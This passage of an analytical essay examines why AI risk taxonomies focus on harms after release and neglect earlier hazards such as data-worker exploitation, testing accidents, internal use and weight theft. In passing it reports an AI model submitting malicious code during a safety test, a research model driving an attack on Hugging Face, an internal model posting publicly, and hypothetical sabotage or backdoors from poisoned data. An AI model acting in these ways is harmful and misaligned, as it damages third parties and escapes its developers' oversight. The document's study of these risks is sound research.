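A released model attracts user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper point out that a model in internal use attracts none of these. If visibility explains the emphasis on release, records of actual events should lean towards release more heavily than lists of possible risks, and they do by a wide margin.

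*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) shows how heavily the AI Incident Database relies on journalists. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, documented by 4,743 reports that came mainly from news and trade media. Its founders modelled it on aviation safety databases, but specialist teams investigate air accidents and nobody does the same for most AI incidents. The editors began recording formal responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias strongly affects the database's statistics.

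The events of summer 2026 also fit this explanation. When Anthropic searched its own records, it found break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. If the company had not disclosed them, they would probably have stayed out of any public database.

Visibility is a weaker explanation for the lists, because they include many dangers that nobody has yet seen, such as an AI system that seizes power. An author who can imagine that could also think of a stolen file without reading about one in the news. Data work is an even clearer exception, because journalists had covered it for years when Galdon Clavell and colleagues published their taxonomy in 2026, yet the taxonomy leaves out data workers.

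### What outsiders can test

Most researchers outside AI companies can test a model only after its release. If this lack of access explains why risk taxonomies underlist pre-release risks, then taxonomies written by people who work at the companies should include those risks more often.

The review by Slattery and colleagues allows a rough check, because it gives the first author's employer for the 20 most cited documents. Seven of these first authors worked at a technology company (Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, ByteDance or Hugging Face). Four of their seven documents (57%) contain a pre-deployment risk, compared with seven of the other 13 (54%). Twenty documents are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a document counts even if it contains only one pre-deployment risk. Still, there is no sign that technology company employees write more complete lists.

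A researcher needs access to measure a danger but not to list it. Outsiders also have trouble studying models after release. Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies hold the logs of users' conversations, the internal reports of safety incidents and the data used for fine-tuning. Access therefore helps explain who does which kind of research, but not why lists of risks concentrate on the period after release.

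### What product law regulates

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in AI regulation to three assumptions inherited from product law: that development and deployment are separate phases, that risks come mainly from use outside the company, and that legal duties begin when a product enters the market. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts much of the research and testing done before then. An official who lists risks to help companies comply with such rules has little reason to include those that arise before release.

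This explanation fits the emphasis on deployment in government documents well, but the timing doesn't fit the risk lists. In 2024, a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, the repository's first 43 documents already placed 65% of their risks after deployment. Older product laws or earlier drafts of the Act may have influenced some authors, though the review has no evidence on this. California's law now covers some internal use, and New York's will from January 2027. If law does shape the lists, those published in the next few years should include more risks that arise before release.

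### Engineers who see harm as someone else's job

Engineers build AI systems largely from modules that other people have made, and they can use a module without knowing how it works inside. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners about how this affects their sense of responsibility. The practitioners worked at companies, at universities or on open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa.

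The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm but thought somebody else should deal with it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment who can't stop a buyer from using it to make gun barrels. Another had assembled a translation system from existing parts to demonstrate its speed. He did not accept full responsibility for the parts, because he hadn't built them, or for biased translations, because he thought the client who put the system into service had "final responsibility".

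Knowledge was divided in the same way. A student building cancer-detection software didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like or how it had produced his data. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry said programme managers acted as a buffer between engineers and users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors because the work was slow and carried little prestige.

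There were exceptions. One engineer watched a client's video of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She may have been the only person on the project to watch it. She worried that the software the client had asked her team to build would report workers who were only taking a break. The team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.

Interviewees also believed that the closer they worked to a particular use, the more control they had over harm and the more clearly they could see it. If people who write risk taxonomies think the same way, they will concentrate on the end of the supply chain. But Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers, not taxonomy writers, and found some of the engineers through existing contacts. The 2026 papers *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* and *No One to Blame* describe the same diffusion of responsibility, but both cite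 this study, so they add little independent support.

The interviews are better evidence about why early hazards persist. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023), a summary of the study, compares OpenAI's response over its data labellers to Nike's early response over sweatshops. Both companies said a subcontractor was responsible for the conditions. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet also arose between a developer and its contractor. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that companies along the chain keep few records, so it is hard to find where a failure began and easy to blame someone else.

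It may be right to give some risks a late date, however. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk can come from the way several suppliers' components interact. Such a risk may not appear until a customer uses the finished system, and no supplier could have found it by checking one component alone.

### The case that the emphasis is right

The simplest explanation for the emphasis on release is that most of the harm happens after it. Suppose a released model has 100 million users and a fault in it seriously harms one in 100,000. That is 1,000 people, about 28 times the number who labelled text for OpenAI at Sama. On this view, a list that gave equal space to harms before and after release would mislead readers about their relative size.

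Release also creates risks that no laboratory test can fully reproduce. Strauss and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour varies with its users' prompts and with the tools and data that other companies connect to it. A company that builds a product on the model may leave out safeguards that the developer's app has. Lawsuits accuse Character.AI, a chatbot company, of designing addictive bots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a fraud in which AI helped criminals steal $25.6 million. They also warn that models can show unexpected abilities after deployment that pre-release checks would miss.

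The severity of known events mostly supports this view. The training and testing accidents of 2026 led to break-ins and some lost data, but no reported deaths or injuries. The comparison is incomplete because events before release are easier to keep secret. It could also change quickly if somebody stole a model its developer considered too dangerous to release. A thief could use the model against anyone, so withholding it from release would not limit the number of people exposed.

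The argument is weaker for hazards that arise during development but do harm after release. If poisoned training data gives a model a backdoor, every customer receives the faulty model. The more customers a model will have, the more important it is to find the fault before release, while the developer still has the only copies. The large number of people exposed is therefore a reason both to monitor released models and to list the early causes of their faults.

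This explanation doesn't apply to much of the harm to data workers, which doesn't depend on a release. OpenAI said it never opened the sexual and violent images that Sama collected for it. If so, the images can't have contributed to any product, but people had still been paid to find them. There are far fewer data workers than users, though a much larger share of them may be harmed. Nobody has a reliable count of the workers or the injuries, so the total harm to the two groups can't be compared.

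The number of people exposed to a risk is a sound basis for deciding where to spend most of a safety budget. But a taxonomy is meant to help people notice what could go wrong, and it can include the theft of model weights in a single line without implying that such theft is as common as fraud.

### Five cases, each with three dates

Wei and Heim distinguish events that did harm from near misses, which could have done harm but didn't. A near miss has no date of harm, so a taxonomy that dated risks only by harm could not place it. One example is the malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted to an open-source project during the UK institute's test, which the project's maintainer refused.

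The table applies three possible dates to one case of each of the five hazards. It uses the definition of deployment in *The AI Risk Repository*, so "pre" means before end users had the system and "post" means afterwards. "Other" means the harm falls in both periods.

| Case | Origin | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of data workers: Sama's labelling for ChatGPT | Terms of the work, by November 2021: pre | Workers read the passages, from November 2021: pre | From late 2021 until after ChatGPT's release a year later: other |
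| Testing accident: the attack on Hugging Face | A test without adequate monitoring, by July 2026: pre | 11–13 July 2026: pre | The same days: pre |
| Internal use: the post on GitHub by OpenAI's long-running model | Staff give the model its tools, by July 2026: pre | The model posts its results, by July 2026: pre | Soon afterwards, to a public contest: pre |
| Weight theft: the leak of Meta's LLaMA | Meta decides to share the weights, by early 2023: pre | Someone posts them online after researchers have received them: post | Whenever somebody misuses a copy: post |
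| Unsafe research: the Zurich experiment on Reddit | The study plan, April 2024: pre | November 2024 to March 2025: pre | From November 2024: pre |

All five cases count as pre-deployment when dated by their origin, four when dated by the event, and three when dated by the harm. Only the classification of the LLaMA leak and the labelling at Sama depends on which date is used.

Some of these codes are debatable. The Hugging Face row is based on the research model that drove most of the attack, although agents running on other models also took part. In the Zurich row, the system is taken to be the researchers' own combination of models and instructions, which never had customers. Dating the case by the commercial models inside it would move the event and the harm to post-deployment. The event and the harm in the GitHub case would also move to post-deployment if internal use counted as deployment.

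Slattery and colleagues would use only one date for each case, the one its source emphasised. They would probably classify the first three cases as pre-deployment and the LLaMA leak as post-deployment. They could classify the Zurich case as either, depending on whether the source described it as bad research or as misuse of a product.

The exercise can't show how much AI harm begins before release, because all five cases are early hazards. It does suggest that the choice of date isn't the main reason the lists include so few of these hazards. If more authors had included cases like these, coders would have classed most of the entries as pre-deployment whichever date they used. The choice matters much more for poisoned or biased training data, where the origin is before release but the event and the harm usually come after it.

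### More categories or more tags

One remedy for these gaps is to add categories, as Slattery and colleagues did when risks didn't fit the scheme they had borrowed. A heading such as "treatment of data workers" reminds an author to consider the subject and gives space to explain what to check, as the guide by Solaiman and colleagues does.

But a longer list doesn't guarantee broader coverage. The documents in the repository cover an average of only 8 of its 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. New categories can also overlap with old ones. For example, an unreleased model that sabotaged its developer's code would belong under both a new category for internal use and the existing one for misaligned goals.

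The alternative is to keep the categories and tag every risk with the stages at which it originates, occurs and does harm, and the people it harms. The LLaMA leak would then appear in searches for risks that begin before release and for risks that do harm after it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues already tag risks by stage, but their tags don't necessarily show where a risk began.

The groups that Richards and colleagues used to sort incidents are a useful start for classifying who was harmed. They include users, the public, employees and organisations, and an incident can belong to more than one. The "employee" group covers anyone harmed while doing a job, so it might not separate a labeller who reads violent text from a translator whose employer makes her use a chatbot. A further tag for people who help to build AI would distinguish the two.

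Tagging takes a lot of work. Replacing one date with three and adding a tag for the people harmed would require about 5,000 more judgements across the repository's 1,725 entries. Many of the original documents don't contain this information, and the coders try not to infer what an author meant, so they would have to leave many tags blank. Someone would also need to test whether different coders choose the same tags.

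Tags are better for risks that a list already includes but assigns to the wrong stage. They can't help with a risk that nobody has listed, which is the more common problem for the five hazards. The best repair is therefore to use both tags and new headings. Data labour and weight theft have a clear subject and deserve headings. Accidents and internal use depend more on when something happens and who is using the model, so tags suit them better. Kwon and Casper suggest a similar approach for the law, in which a company's duties would depend on whether it relies on a system's work, gives the system access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Unsafe research practices probably need both, because a heading would prompt authors to include them and tags would show whom they harmed.

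Neither remedy would supply the missing reports. Wei and Heim describe how other industries collect information separately from different kinds of workers. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a separate system for research reactors. AI could have separate channels for data workers and test engineers. Widder and Nafus suggest that companies could routinely ask their suppliers whether labellers received an appropriate wage, as buyers of physical goods often do.

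A voluntary channel works only if people feel safe using it. Wei and Heim note that the threat of fines can deter reporting, so few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. For data workers, the channel would also have to override any confidentiality agreement that stops them from describing their working conditions.
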